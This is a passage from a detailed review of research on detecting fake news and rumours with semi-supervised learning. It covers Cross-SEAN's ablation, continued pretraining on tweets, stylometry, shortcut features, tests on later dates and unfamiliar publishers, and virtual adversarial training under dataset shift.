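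A pool of unlabelled posts can also show that people write about the spray in two distinct tones, but not which tone goes with falsehood. Suppose 400 of 1,000 posts are alarmed, full of capitals and exclamation marks, and 600 are calm. The table gives two invented situations with this mix of tones.

| Situation | False posts among the 400 alarmed | False posts among the 600 calm | Accuracy of calling alarmed posts fake |
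|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened parents spread a rumour | 300 | 100 | 80% |
| Angry doctors rebut a calm-sounding hoax | 100 | 300 | 40% |

A model that had learned only the tones would need a few labels to tell these situations apart. Of ten labelled alarmed posts, seven or eight should be false in the first situation and two or three in the second. The cluster assumption is that posts in the same cluster mostly share a label, so a single label could stand for a whole cluster. But even in the first situation a quarter of the alarmed posts are genuine, so the label of one picked at random has a one-in-four chance of being misleading.

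The cluster assumption looks doubtful for CTF, the dataset behind Cross-SEAN. When Paka and colleagues plotted the tweets' vectors in two dimensions, the fake and genuine tweets overlapped, while the unlabelled ones separated by topic. Two-dimensional plots can hide differences, so this evidence is only suggestive. Dogo grouped news articles by topic without labels, but needed labels to measure the groups' purity, the share of articles that belong to the most common class in their group.

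Unlabelled tweets can help a detector indirectly by teaching it general writing habits and topic vocabulary, which let it apply what it learned from labelled posts to near-synonyms. The detector still needs the labels to learn how wording relates to falsehood.

### Cross-SEAN's ablation

Paka and colleagues tested how much the unlabelled tweets help by training Cross-SEAN with different combinations of its three losses: the ordinary loss, adversarial training (L_AT) and VAT. Only VAT uses both unlabelled and labelled tweets; the other two use only labelled ones.

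| Losses used | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.910 | 0.907 |
| Ordinary and adversarial | 0.936 | 0.930 |
| Ordinary and VAT | 0.936 | 0.930 |
| Adversarial and VAT | 0.854 | 0.860 |
| All three | 0.954 | 0.953 |

VAT raised F1 by 0.023, with or without adversarial training. On a test set of about 3,200 tweets, adding it to the other two losses cut errors from about 205 to 147. That drop is probably too large to come from chance in the choice of test tweets, although the table gives only one score per version and no range over repeated runs.

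The gain could still have come from the labelled tweets. Adversarial training, which uses no unlabelled tweets, improved the ordinary model by exactly as much as VAT did. In Sachan and colleagues' experiment on film reviews, applying VAT only to labelled reviews gave about half of its benefit. Cross-SEAN's formula averages the VAT loss over all tweets, which gives the 42,000 labelled ones less than 0.4% of the weight. But VAT on those 42,000 alone might have worked just as well, and the ablation doesn't include that version.

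Paka and colleagues also never compared tuned word embeddings with untuned ones, although tuning them on unlabelled tweets is the step most likely to teach style. The ablation's score of 0.907 for the ordinary loss already includes whatever the tuning contributed. They expected the tuning to capture the "linguistic, syntactic and contextual composition" of tweets, but an embedding layer stores one set of numbers per word, so it can hold little about syntax.

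VAT can also help without teaching a model how people write. Paka and colleagues report that it made training smoother. This is an expected effect of regularisation, which covers any measure that stops a model from memorising its training data. Regularisation can raise accuracy whatever the unlabelled text contains.

### An experiment that would isolate style

A better test would use a text-only classifier, a few hundred labelled tweets, and equal amounts of different kinds of unlabelled text.

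| Unlabelled text | Written like tweets | About the topic |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Tweets about other subjects | Yes | No |
| News articles about COVID-19 | No | Yes |
| Tweets about COVID-19 | Yes | Yes |

Researchers would run embedding tuning and VAT separately on each kind of text, and also run VAT on the labelled tweets alone. The benefit would come from general habits of tweeting if tweets about other subjects helped nearly as much as tweets about COVID-19, and from the topic if news articles about COVID-19 helped as much.

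A test of whether the model had learned how false tweets differ from true ones would need true and false tweets on the same subjects, from accounts that are not in the training data. Otherwise the model could score well by recognising topics or sources, as it can on CTF.

### Continued pretraining on tweets

Studies of continued pretraining come closer to this design because they compare a language model before and after further training on unlabelled text. In *COVID-Twitter-BERT*, Müller, Salathé and Kummervold (2020) further trained BERT-large, the larger version of Google's BERT, on tweets about the coronavirus. They collected 160 million tweets from January to April 2020 and kept 22.5 million after removing retweets and near-duplicates. They replaced all usernames and links with standard markers, so the new model, CT-BERT, could not learn which accounts or websites people mentioned.

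They then fine-tuned both models on five labelled tasks. The last column gives CT-BERT's improvement in F1 over the other model, as a share of the improvement a perfect score would have given.

| Task | BERT-large | CT-BERT | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 tweets: personal story or news | 0.931 | 0.949 | 26% |
| Tweets about vaccines: attitude | 0.824 | 0.869 | 25% |
| Tweets about maternal vaccines: attitude | 0.696 | 0.748 | 17% |
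| General tweets: sentiment | 0.620 | 0.654 | 9% |
| Film reviews: sentiment | 0.937 | 0.944 | 11% |

If CT-BERT had mainly learned how people tweet, it should have improved more on general tweets than on film reviews. By this measure, it improved slightly less on the tweets, and its large gains were all on health topics, which suggests that it learned more about the topic than about how people tweet. In plain F1, however, its score rose by 3.4 points on general tweets and only 0.7 on film reviews, partly because the reviews had so little room for improvement. The COVID-19 tweets also came from the collection used for pretraining, so CT-BERT had probably already been trained on their text, though not their labels.

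None of these tasks was fake news detection. CT-BERT's best-known result in fake news detection came in the Constraint 2021 shared task, a competition to classify social media posts about COVID-19 as real or fake. The task had 6,420 posts for training and 2,140 for the final test. Glazkova, Glazkov and Trifonov (2020), in *g2tmn at Constraint@AAAI2021*, combined three CT-BERT models and came first of 166 teams, with a weighted F1 of 98.69%.

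CT-BERT's advantage over general-purpose models was small. On the validation posts, with the same text preparation, BERT-base got an F1 of 96.75% for fake posts, RoBERTa-large 97.62% and CT-BERT 98.07%. RoBERTa-large is the fairer comparison because BERT-base is much smaller, and the gap between RoBERTa-large and CT-BERT is about ten posts. *Transformer based Automatic COVID-19 Fake News Detection System* (Gundapu and Mamidi, 2021) used three general-purpose models and came fifth on the test set with an F1 of 98.55%, about three posts behind the winners.

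Signs of where a post came from mattered at least as much. When Glazkova and colleagues removed hashtags, links and emoji, RoBERTa's F1 fell by 1.8 points, four times the gap between RoBERTa and CT-BERT. They kept mentions of other accounts because a mention of a major news channel such as CNN tended to indicate a real post. After the competition, Das, Basak and Dutta added a rule based on usernames and link domains (*A Heuristic-driven Ensemble Framework for COVID-19 Fake News Detection*, 2021). It raised their F1 from 98.31% to 98.83%, above the winning score.

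The winning system's errors also followed topics. It often accepted false reports of infection numbers, and could reject true posts about vaccines or politics.

Later comparisons found no consistent benefit from pretraining on tweets. In *Testing the Generalization of Neural Language Models for COVID-19 Misinformation Detection*, Wahle, Ashok and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned 15 models on five datasets and scored them by macro-F1. Two of the datasets contain only tweets: CMU-MisCov19, with tweets labelled in 17 categories, and COVID-CQ, with tweets labelled by their attitude to a drug treatment.

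| Model | Specialised training text | CMU-MisCov19 | COVID-CQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa | None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| BERTweet | General tweets | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| CT-BERT | Tweets about COVID-19 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| COVID-RoBERTa | Research papers about COVID-19 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

BERTweet did no better than BERT on either set of tweets, and CT-BERT was the best of all 15 models on one set and among the weakest on the other. These models differ in size and design as well as in training text. RoBERTa and COVID-RoBERTa are more closely matched, and COVID-RoBERTa's extra training lowered the score by 0.13 on one dataset and raised it by 0.14 on the other. Wahle and colleagues concluded that pretraining on text about COVID-19 gave no general advantage.

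In *Bag of Lies*, Gevers and Daelemans (2024) ran the experiment closest to the one proposed above. They continued BERT's pretraining on different texts about COVID-19, then fine-tuned it on Check-COVID, a set of claims that scientific evidence either supports or refutes. To separate the effect of facts from that of wording, they had GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase extracts from research papers and rewrite the same extracts to be false. They also repeated the pretraining with the words in random order. The table gives macro-F1 for BERT-base. For the papers and their rewrites, it shows results from the larger of two samples (10,000 texts).

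| Text for continued pretraining | Normal word order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | Not applicable |
| Similar claims on other topics | 62.6 | Not tested |
| Check-COVID's own texts | 65.0 | 62.6 |
| Research papers | 60.7 | 63.2 |
| Paraphrased papers | 64.3 | 65.1 |
| Papers rewritten to be false | 63.9 | 64.0 |
| Reddit comments | 64.6 | 64.6 |

False text helped as much as true text, so the model was not learning which claims were correct. Reddit comments, the closest of these sources to tweets, helped just as much when their words were shuffled. Shuffling destroys sentence structure, which is a large part of writing style, so the benefit probably came from vocabulary and which words occur together. Similar claims on other topics gave no significant improvement, which also suggests that the benefit depends on the topic.

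These differences are small, and repeated runs of the same model often varied by about three points. With BERT-large, which started at 65.6, none of the texts made a significant difference, so larger models may benefit less from this kind of training. González Silot and colleagues' classifier, which was also pretrained on tweets, did well on CTF but failed on other collections of COVID-19 tweets.

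### Whether false news has its own style

Even a model that had learned style perfectly could not use it to detect false posts unless they were written differently from genuine ones. In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017) tested for such a difference in 1,627 articles from nine publishers, published over seven weekdays shortly before the 2016 US election. Three publishers were mainstream and six were hyperpartisan, meaning extremely one-sided, on the left or the right. BuzzFeed journalists had checked the articles claim by claim, and the researchers counted as fake those rated mostly false or a mixture of true and false.

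The study used stylometry, the statistical measurement of writing style. Its measures included short sequences of characters, common words such as "the", parts of speech and readability scores. Style separated hyperpartisan from mainstream articles with an F1 of 0.78, and satire from both with an F1 of 0.81. For fake news, F1 was only 0.46.

To compare left-wing and right-wing style, the researchers trained a classifier to separate the two groups by their 250 most common words, removed the words that helped it most, and repeated the process. When two groups have similar styles, only a few words distinguish them, so the classifier soon fails. By this test, left-wing and right-wing articles were closer in style to each other than to mainstream ones.

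Recognising a hyperpartisan style is not enough to identify fake news. Among articles that made factual claims, hyperpartisan publishers produced 291 fake articles and 458 true ones, while mainstream publishers produced only 8 fake ones. A perfect detector of hyperpartisan articles would therefore catch 97% of the fake news, but 61% of the articles it flagged would be true.

Style works better for identifying who wrote something. In *How Many Users Are Enough?* (2019), Nasrin, Choo and colleagues tried to find Twitter accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" whose staff posed as Americans. They reasoned that one employee may run several accounts, and that those accounts should share a style even if their topics differ. Their data included 2,284 known troll accounts and 701,614 random US accounts, with up to 200 tweets from each.

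A classifier that used only common words reached an F1 of 0.683. Adding style features (such as punctuation and word length) and behaviour features (such as the number of links) raised F1 to 0.754. In a separate experiment on the validation accounts, removing only the style features lowered F1 from 0.766 to 0.695.

The researchers then used self-training, adding up to ten of the most likely trolls from an unlabelled pool to the training data in each of 25 rounds. F1 rose to 0.770. Based on the reported precision and recall, the number of ordinary accounts wrongly flagged fell from about 60 to about 38, but the model missed eight more of the 229 trolls in the test set. Nasrin and colleagues report that F1 improved by nearly 4% with fewer than 100 labelled troll accounts.

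This is good evidence that unlabelled tweets can help a model learn a style under favourable conditions. The unlabelled pool contained 925 more accounts from the same organisation, and the label depended on who the author was, which was settled before the text was written. But a troll can post a true statement, and these accounts also posted about music and birthdays. The classifier also mistook some politically active Americans for trolls.

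Stylometry can help show whether a person or a program wrote an article, but that doesn't establish whether the article is true. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019) raises the possibility that truth and lies differ more subtly in style when a machine writes both. If a newsroom and a hoaxer use the same language model, its stylistic patterns will appear in both accurate and invented stories, and a detector of machine-written text would flag them all.

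### Shortcuts and reworded news

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on whether a post is true. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, measured how readily detectors learn shortcuts by creating them on purpose:

1. Sort posts by a feature such as positive or negative sentiment.
2. Choose training posts so that the feature goes with the label, for example negative posts that are mostly false and positive ones that are mostly true.
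3. Reverse the pairing in the test set.
4. Compare the result with that of a model trained on a random set of the same size.

The figures below are accuracies on PHEME for a detector based on DeBERTa, another variant of BERT. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the wording of a post is to a language model.

| Feature | Random training set | Pairing reversed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 89.7% | 31.0% |
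| Subjective or neutral wording | 85.4% | 70.7% |
| Topic | 79.7% | 64.1% |
| Perplexity | 82.5% | 42.1% |

In PHEME as a whole, false and genuine posts were largely alike on all four features. The detector still relied on these features when they helped tell the two apart in the training set. A model trained on the frightened parents' posts would misjudge the angry doctors' posts in the same way. Judging by the percentages, each PHEME test may have had only a few dozen posts, so the size of each drop in accuracy is uncertain. On some other datasets, accuracy stayed the same or rose.

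Wan and colleagues also had a language model reword true and false posts while keeping their meaning, and again reversed the link between wording and label in the test. Averaged over 16 datasets, plain rewording cut the DeBERTa detector's accuracy from 80.2% to 11.2%. A score that far below chance means the detector had learned to classify the wording almost perfectly and little else. A complete reversal is a worst case, so these figures don't predict how often detectors fail in ordinary use.

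Language models that were prompted rather than trained on the datasets were much steadier. Llama 3 fell from 58.8% to 54.8%, and Mistral from 53.9% to 52.6%. Both started not far above chance, but they are far weaker than the models of 2026.

Summarising every post before training and testing raised the DeBERTa detector's accuracy on reworded posts from 11.2% to 36.2%. But summaries remove much of a post's style, which Cross-SEAN was supposed to learn from unlabelled tweets.

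### Style as one signal among several

Researchers who find style useful rarely propose judging truth by style alone. Potthast and colleagues suggest using it to screen articles before a slower check of the facts. In their corpus, a perfect detector of hyperpartisan articles would have reduced the number to check from 1,563 to 749 and missed only 8 of the 299 fake ones. Their actual classifier was less accurate, so it would save less checking.

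*Angry but Accurate* (Choi, 2026) gives a more modest estimate, based on tweets. Choi used a language model to find 264,737 tweets that supported or opposed false claims about COVID-19. A second classifier then sorted these tweets into the two groups using 23 features of the text and the account, including emotion, toxicity, length and number of followers, without access to what the tweets asserted. It was right 62% of the time on a balanced set, where guessing would get 50%. The language model's labels were about 83% accurate, which may have hidden part of the difference between the groups.

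Even a signal this weak can help fact-checkers decide what to check first. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 62% of false posts and 62% of genuine posts. Among 1,000 posts about the flu spray, 100 of them false, it would flag 62 false posts and 342 genuine ones. Fact-checkers who read all 404 flagged posts would find 62 false ones, compared with about 40 if they read 404 posts chosen at random.

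Contrary to what people expect, tweets opposing false claims contained more anger, disgust and sadness than tweets supporting them. If one tweet of each kind were picked at random, the opposing tweet would be angrier about 55% of the time. Choi warns that moderation systems that treat negative emotion as a sign of misinformation may suppress corrections. In the flu spray example, such a system could put an exasperated pharmacist's rebuttal at the top of the list of suspected fakes. Only labels from this event, or a check of the claim itself, would reveal the mistake.

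## Tests on emerging events and unfamiliar datasets, 2021 to 2026

The tests of Cross-SEAN did not recreate the conditions of a new rumour. From 2021 onwards, researchers tested detectors under harder conditions, using little-known rumours, later dates, unfamiliar publishers and separate datasets. Most of these tests used no unlabelled data, but they show how much performance a detector can lose, and therefore how much a pool of unlabelled data would have to restore. A 2026 study tested virtual adversarial training (VAT) on unfamiliar datasets.

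### ENDEMIC and small rumour clusters

Bansal and colleagues, from the group behind Cross-SEAN, built a detector called ENDEMIC to catch false tweets early. Like Cross-SEAN, it processes a tweet's text with a bidirectional LSTM and trains with three losses, one of which is VAT on labelled and unlabelled tweets. It adds a graph of about 51 million users and tweets, which links users to their followers and their tweets, and tweets to their retweets. A program called GraphSAGE summarises the surroundings of each user and tweet in 768 numbers.

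ENDEMIC also uses up to 50 sentences from web pages, while Cross-SEAN used ten. Bansal and colleagues wanted this evidence to match what was online at the time of each tweet. But they ran the searches for the test tweets during the test, so the results could include fact-checks published after the tweets, as Cross-SEAN's could.

The researchers tested ENDEMIC in three ways. The general test used a random sample of tweets. For the early test, they looked for small clusters of labelled tweets about the same rumour, then collected more tweets about those rumours, with a limit on the tweets' age. The third test masked features that change over time, such as likes and follower counts. The table gives accuracy for ENDEMIC and four of the nine other models. HAN and MixText use only text, FNED is an early-detection model that also learns from unlabelled posts, and dEFEND relies on users' comments.

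| Model | Unlabelled tweets | General test | Small clusters | Changing features masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | No | 0.865 | 0.850 | 0.858 |
| MixText | Yes | 0.875 | 0.865 | 0.860 |
| FNED | Yes | 0.911 | 0.901 | 0.892 |
| dEFEND | No | 0.890 | 0.800 | 0.768 |
| ENDEMIC | Yes | 0.937 | 0.918 | 0.928 |

dEFEND lost nine points on the small clusters because it relies on comments and does badly when a tweet has few of them. HAN, which was trained without unlabelled tweets, lost only 1.5 points, so the stability of MixText and ENDEMIC doesn't have to come from the unlabelled pool. Bansal and colleagues didn't test a version of ENDEMIC without VAT.

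ENDEMIC scored one point higher when its changing features, such as likes and follower counts, were masked. This difference is too small to interpret as evidence that those features hurt performance, because the scores of HAN and MixText, which have no such features, also changed by 0.8 and 0.5 points.

The small clusters are only mildly novel. They came from the same labelled collection as the training data, and Bansal and colleagues don't say that they removed these rumours from the training set. A small cluster may also be an old rumour that never spread. Even if the training set didn't include these claims, they concerned the same pandemic, and the same search terms and labelling rules produced both sets.

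Bansal and colleagues also attached descriptions to the graph's nodes, including "user", "retweet" and "fake tweet", but they don't say whether the test tweets had the "fake tweet" description. If those tweets did, the model had access to the answers.

### Unfamiliar publishers

The source of an article can reveal its label even when the text contains no account features. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa on articles from NELA, a family of news collections that labels publishers rather than single articles. With a random split, the model classified 96.9% of articles correctly. When they kept each publisher entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, average accuracy fell to 80.4%. Accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 90% across five ways of dividing the publishers, and was higher on publishers that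 resembled those in the training set.

Zhou and colleagues tested what RoBERTa was learning by shuffling the labels among the publishers, so that "reliable" and "unreliable" no longer meant anything. RoBERTa still reached 95.0% on a random split, which it could do only by learning to recognise each article's publisher and that publisher's label. A score of 96.9% on such a split is therefore almost no evidence that a model can recognise unreliable news.

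Time mattered much less in this study. Models trained on articles from 2018 showed no clear downward trend in accuracy when the researchers tested them on each month of 2019.

Verhoeven and colleagues used a larger and cleaner version of the NELA data. Leaving right-leaning publishers out of training cut the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) from 0.56 to 0.19. Among unreliable sites, leaving out conspiracy and pseudoscience sites lowered the MCC by only 0.01, but leaving out those classed as "questionable" lowered it by 0.20. The researchers suggest that questionable sites are harder to recognise because they imitate reliable news, whereas conspiracy sites tend to write about different subjects.

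Performance on unfamiliar publishers also depended heavily on the variety of publishers in the training data. When Verhoeven and colleagues kept only the most prolific publisher in each category, the gap in MCC between familiar and unfamiliar publishers grew from about 0.10 to about 0.50. The model still had hundreds of thousands of training articles, so more text from the same few publishers would not have closed the gap.

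### Rumours from a later date

Testing on later dates matters more for rumours, because the label applies to the claim, and claims appear and disappear with events. Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023), in *It's about Time*, sorted four rumour collections by date, trained models on the oldest 70% of posts and tested them on the latest 20%. They sorted rumours and non-rumours separately in Twitter16 because the two groups came from different periods. The table gives macro-F1 for the three English collections.

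| Collection | BERT, random split | BERT, later posts | BERTweet, random split | BERTweet, later posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 87.9 | 52.9 | 90.4 | 57.4 |
| Twitter16 | 91.5 | 47.2 | 89.3 | 45.1 |
| PHEME | 84.8 | 73.7 | 85.0 | 71.6 |

On Twitter15 and Twitter16, the scores on later posts are close to chance. Each dataset has only about 80 to 150 test posts, so the exact figures are uncertain. On PHEME, which has 1,161 test posts, the scores fall less, but still by more than ten points. The PHEME task was to separate rumours from other posts, not false claims from true ones.

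BERTweet is the closest model in this experiment to one that uses a general unlabelled pool, because it was pretrained on ordinary tweets before being trained on labels. It lost 33 points on Twitter15, compared with BERT's 35, even though it should model the language of tweets better. On later posts, it scored higher than BERT on one collection and lower on the other two. BERTweet also had an unfair advantage, since its pretraining took place after the events in all these collections.

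Nearly identical posts explain only a little of the inflation in scores from random splits. In a random split of Twitter15, 35 of the 149 test posts were nearly identical to a training post, and BERT classified all 35 correctly. Based on the counts Mu and colleagues report, BERT would still have been right on 102 of the other 114, or 89%, compared with 57% on later posts. Most of the benefit of a random split must therefore come from looser similarities, such as different posts about the same event.

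Using signals other than the text did not prevent accuracy from falling on later posts. In *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (Mu, Song and colleagues, 2023), a model that analyses the network of replies was trained to sort Twitter15 posts into the collection's four labels. Its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 41.5% when it was tested on later posts. Accuracy tended to be higher when the training and test posts shared more words.

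Models that used only replies were sometimes more stable. On one collection from the Chinese platform Weibo, a model that used only the comments on a post scored 92.9% with a random split and 93.8% on later posts. On another Weibo collection, its score fell from 92.5% to 85.1%. Comments under false rumours often contained words such as "false" and "really?", which don't depend on the topic. Such words could help detect the flu spray rumour, where the first doubters might reply within minutes. However, the genuine posts came from mainstream media accounts and drew more comments about daily life, so the model may partly have learned how people talk to news organisations.

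The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a new subject on which to test detectors. In *Unseen Fake News Detection Through Casual Debiasing*, Gong, Sinnott and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on general rumours from Twitter and tested them on COVID-19 rumours from Weibo, then did the reverse. About 63% of the test rumours were false in both cases, so a program that called everything fake would be right about 63% of the time. None of the eight existing models did better than that, with accuracies from 46% to 63%, even though one had access to the unlabelled test posts. The language changed along with the subject, so the new event may not be the main reason they failed.

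Gong and colleagues' method uses no posts about the new event. During training, it estimates whether each labelled post follows a pattern that holds across events, based on how well the classifier predicts the post's label and how well the post's text predicts who replied to whom. It then gives less weight to posts that seem to depend on one event. Accuracy rose to 75.4% on Weibo and 69.3% on Twitter, the only scores in the comparison that beat labelling everything fake. The improvement came from weighting the labelled posts differently, without adding more.

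### A general pool of posts and replies

Cui and Jia (2025), in *Graph Representation Learning with Massive Unlabeled Data for Rumor Detection*, ran the kind of ablation that Paka and colleagues left out. They collected about 210,000 unlabelled Weibo posts on any subject from 2022 and 2023, together with the replies. One of their methods hides half of the posts in a conversation and trains the model to reconstruct them from the rest. Because the model can also train this way on labelled conversations, they could measure the effect of the reconstruction task separately from that of the added unlabelled data.

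| Training | Weibo | DRWeibo |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 93.1% | 85.6% |
| Reconstruction of labelled conversations added | 93.8% | 86.8% |
| Unlabelled conversations added too | 94.8% | 88.5% |

DRWeibo is a newer collection of rumours from 2012 to 2022. Adding the unlabelled pool raised scores by 1.0 and 1.7 points in the table, and by between 1.1 and 1.4 points with two other methods. The gain is probably real, because it appeared in all six comparisons, each averaged over ten random splits. This is good evidence that a general pool can help when the labelled posts resemble the test posts.

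Cui and Jia argue that their pool also makes detectors better at handling new topics and later periods. The experiment can't show this, because the random splits put rumours from every period in both the training and test sets. A chronological split of the same data would have tested it.

### VAT on unfamiliar news

The most direct test of VAT under distribution shift is by Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*. They considered two ways to use a large news collection that has labels only for its publishers. One is to use each publisher's label as a proxy label for its articles. The other is to ignore these labels and apply VAT to the text.

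They used three smaller datasets with labels for single articles:

- Kaggle, from a public competition, has about 26,000 articles, mostly on politics.
- FNN (FakeNewsNet) has about 18,000, mostly on entertainment, and three-quarters of them are genuine.
- ISOT has about 45,000, mostly on politics. All its genuine articles come from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones come from many other sites.

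The large collection was NELA 2019, which had about 408,000 articles for training after Kishi and colleagues dropped publishers with mixed or missing ratings. They trained BERT in three ways: on each small dataset alone, with VAT on the NELA articles, and with NELA's publisher labels. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

| Trained on | Tested on | Labelled articles only | With VAT | With publisher labels |
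|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Kaggle | 0.631 | 0.636 | 0.629 |
| FNN | FNN | 0.768 | 0.785 | 0.756 |
| ISOT | ISOT | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| Kaggle | FNN | 0.437 | 0.443 | 0.572 |
| Kaggle | ISOT | 0.816 | 0.616 | 0.927 |
| FNN | Kaggle | 0.462 | 0.540 | 0.665 |
| FNN | ISOT | 0.482 | 0.461 | 0.940 |
| ISOT | Kaggle | 0.354 | 0.401 | 0.704 |
| ISOT | FNN | 0.224 | 0.232 | 0.589 |

When the training and test articles came from the same dataset, VAT raised F1 by 0.7 points on average, and publisher labels lowered it by the same amount. On unfamiliar datasets, publisher labels raised F1 in every case, by an average of 27.0 points. VAT raised it in four cases and lowered it in two. On average it lowered F1 by 1.4 points, almost entirely because of a 20-point fall when the model was trained on Kaggle and tested on ISOT.

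The average does not show that five of the six models tested on an unfamiliar dataset had a lower macro-F1 than a coin toss before VAT. A coin toss would get about 0.50 on Kaggle and ISOT, and 0.47 on FNN. The ISOT model had an accuracy of 54.8% and a macro-F1 of 0.354 on Kaggle. A program that gave every article the same label would get exactly these scores if 54.8% of the articles had that label. VAT improved the model by nearly five points, but it still did worse than a coin toss.

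VAT's strongest result came from training on FNN and testing on Kaggle. F1 rose from 0.462 to 0.540, the only time VAT took a model from worse than a coin toss to better than one. But accuracy was only 54.4%, slightly lower than that of a program that gives every article the same label.

Only the model trained on Kaggle and tested on ISOT had learned something useful for another dataset. It scored 0.816 without the unlabelled pool, but VAT removed nearly two-thirds of its advantage over random guessing, a loss that far outweighs the small gains elsewhere.

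### Why VAT failed where publisher labels helped

VAT trains a model to make stable predictions, whether or not they are correct. Kishi and colleagues suggest that, when the datasets differ, VAT can therefore spread the biases of the labelled data across the unlabelled pool. The model's predictions become more consistent, but its decision boundary is in the wrong place for the test articles.

If a model trained on Kaggle gives a genuine NELA article a 0.90 probability of being fake, VAT barely penalises the mistake as long as the prediction is stable, because VAT uses no label. Training with the publisher label "genuine" gives a cross-entropy loss of −ln 0.10, or 2.30, which pushes the prediction strongly towards the right answer, although publisher labels will sometimes be wrong for particular articles.

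*C-Score* (2026) describes a similar problem with pseudo-labels. When unlabelled examples come from a different distribution, a model's confidence may no longer indicate whether its pseudo-labels are right. Oliver and colleagues also found, in experiments on images, that mismatched unlabelled data could do more harm than good.

This explanation is plausible but doesn't fully account for the results. Kishi and colleagues call the step from Kaggle to ISOT highly divergent, but both datasets, like the NELA pool, consist mostly of political news, and without VAT the Kaggle model did better on ISOT than on its own test set. When models were trained and tested on the same dataset, VAT gave its largest gain on FNN, whose entertainment news least resembles the pool. Topic similarity is therefore a poor guide to whether VAT will help.

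Chance in training could also explain part of the 20-point fall in the Kaggle experiment. Kishi and colleagues report one score for each setting, with no range over repeated runs. A model that learns a fragile rule may transfer well in one run and badly in the next. Repeating the experiment with different random starting weights would show whether the fall is typical.

### What the publisher labels taught

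A model trained on NELA alone scored 0.671 on Kaggle, 0.600 on FNN and 0.961 on ISOT. In five of the six tests on an unfamiliar dataset, it did better than a model trained on NELA and one of the small labelled datasets. The exception was the model trained on NELA and ISOT, which scored 0.704 on Kaggle. Most of the 27-point gain from publisher labels therefore came from replacing a narrow training set with a broad one.

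NELA 2019 has 261 publishers, and that variety probably matters more than the dataset's size, given what Verhoeven and colleagues found when they reduced the number of publishers. A model that has to classify articles from many sites can't rely as much on patterns specific to one.

The high scores on ISOT may simply reflect models recognising Reuters articles. Every genuine article in the dataset comes from Reuters, so a model can classify it almost perfectly this way. Kishi and colleagues conclude that this makes ISOT unsuitable for testing whether detectors work on new data. The same weakness may also affect their own results, because the wider NELA collections include Reuters. If the 2019 edition labels Reuters as reliable, a model trained on it could learn to recognise the agency's style and use that to classify ISOT articles.

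No method scored above 0.704 on the Kaggle test articles, even though the same models did much better on other datasets. Kishi and colleagues consider the lower scores more realistic, because the competition's fixed split leaves fewer similar articles in both the training and test sets. The scores could also be low because many of the test labels are wrong, in which case small differences between methods mean little.

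### From NELA 2019 to NELA 2020

Kishi and colleagues also tested the NELA 2019 model on more than a million articles from the 2020 edition. The labelling rules were the same, but macro-F1 fell from 0.787 to 0.613. They attribute the drop to the passage of time or to changes in the mix of publishers.

Changes in the mix of publishers and labels are the more likely explanation. The number of publishers in the full collection roughly doubled, from 261 to 519, and the share of articles labelled fake rose from 22% to 52%. When Verhoeven and colleagues limited their own test across years to publishers from the training set, a model trained on 2019 articles had an MCC of 0.44 on articles from that year and 0.40 on those from 2020, a much smaller drop.

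### Language models without training examples

Kishi and colleagues compared all these detectors with two language models that judged whether each article was true or false without any labelled examples. A small Llama 3.1 model scored 0.667 on Kaggle, 0.604 on FNN and 0.851 on ISOT. It outperformed every BERT model tested on an unfamiliar dataset, with or without VAT, except those that also had publisher labels. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B did much worse, scoring 0.439, 0.360 and 0.642, because it classified too many articles as fake.

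Larger models that reason before answering can do better. On a sample of 28,000 articles, Verhoeven and colleagues found an MCC of 0.52 for a DeepSeek reasoning model and 0.41 for their fine-tuned classifier. The DeepSeek model's written reasoning often drew on useful prior information about the reliability of publishers and people, which makes the test easier than classifying breaking news. The articles were several years old, so the model's pretraining data may have covered the same events, or even included the same articles, whereas it would contain nothing about the flu spray rumour an hour after the first post.

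### How far the VAT result applies to tweets

Kishi and colleagues tested VAT on news articles, which are much longer than tweets and usually follow a publisher's house style. A general pool of tweets might help more with short, informal posts than the pool of articles did in their tests. But Miyato and colleagues found that VAT made a classifier worse on short film reviews, so tweets could also be harder for VAT than articles.

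The experiment included only one semi-supervised method, and its labelled training sets were large, at 15,000 to 40,000 articles, which usually limits how much unlabelled data can help. It also didn't include VAT on the labelled articles alone, so it's uncertain whether the unlabelled pool produced even the 0.7-point gain within datasets.

The most important limit for emerging misinformation is that the unlabelled data did not come from the events or datasets used for testing. When Kishi and colleagues trained on Kaggle and tested on ISOT, the 408,000 unlabelled articles came from neither dataset, so the model could not adapt to the articles it had to classify. Dong and colleagues' two-path network had the same disadvantage on PHEME, where its unlabelled tweets came only from earlier events. By 10:00 on Monday, a detector for the flu spray rumour could instead train on unlabelled posts about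 the spray itself.

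## Learning from unlabelled posts about the new event, 2021 to 2026

A model can learn how people post from a general pool of tweets. A pool collected after a story breaks also contains the story's names and slang, and the arguments people are having about it. Researchers have used such pools to train detectors to ignore the differences between old and new events, and have used language models to label the posts. Others have trained models on conversations from the same platform to learn how people reply to one another.

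In nearly all these experiments, researchers treat an old event, such as the 2015 Germanwings crash, as new by hiding its labels from the model. They can then test the model against those labels, but if a language model was trained after the event, its training data may already include which claims turned out to be true.

### Making old and new events look alike

A classifier can mistake topic for truth, as in the example of the flu spray and the flood. One remedy is to remove the topic from the information it uses. In 2021, Ding, Guo and colleagues, in *MetaDetector*, combined labelled posts about one event with unlabelled posts about another:

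1. A convolutional network turns each post into 32 numbers.
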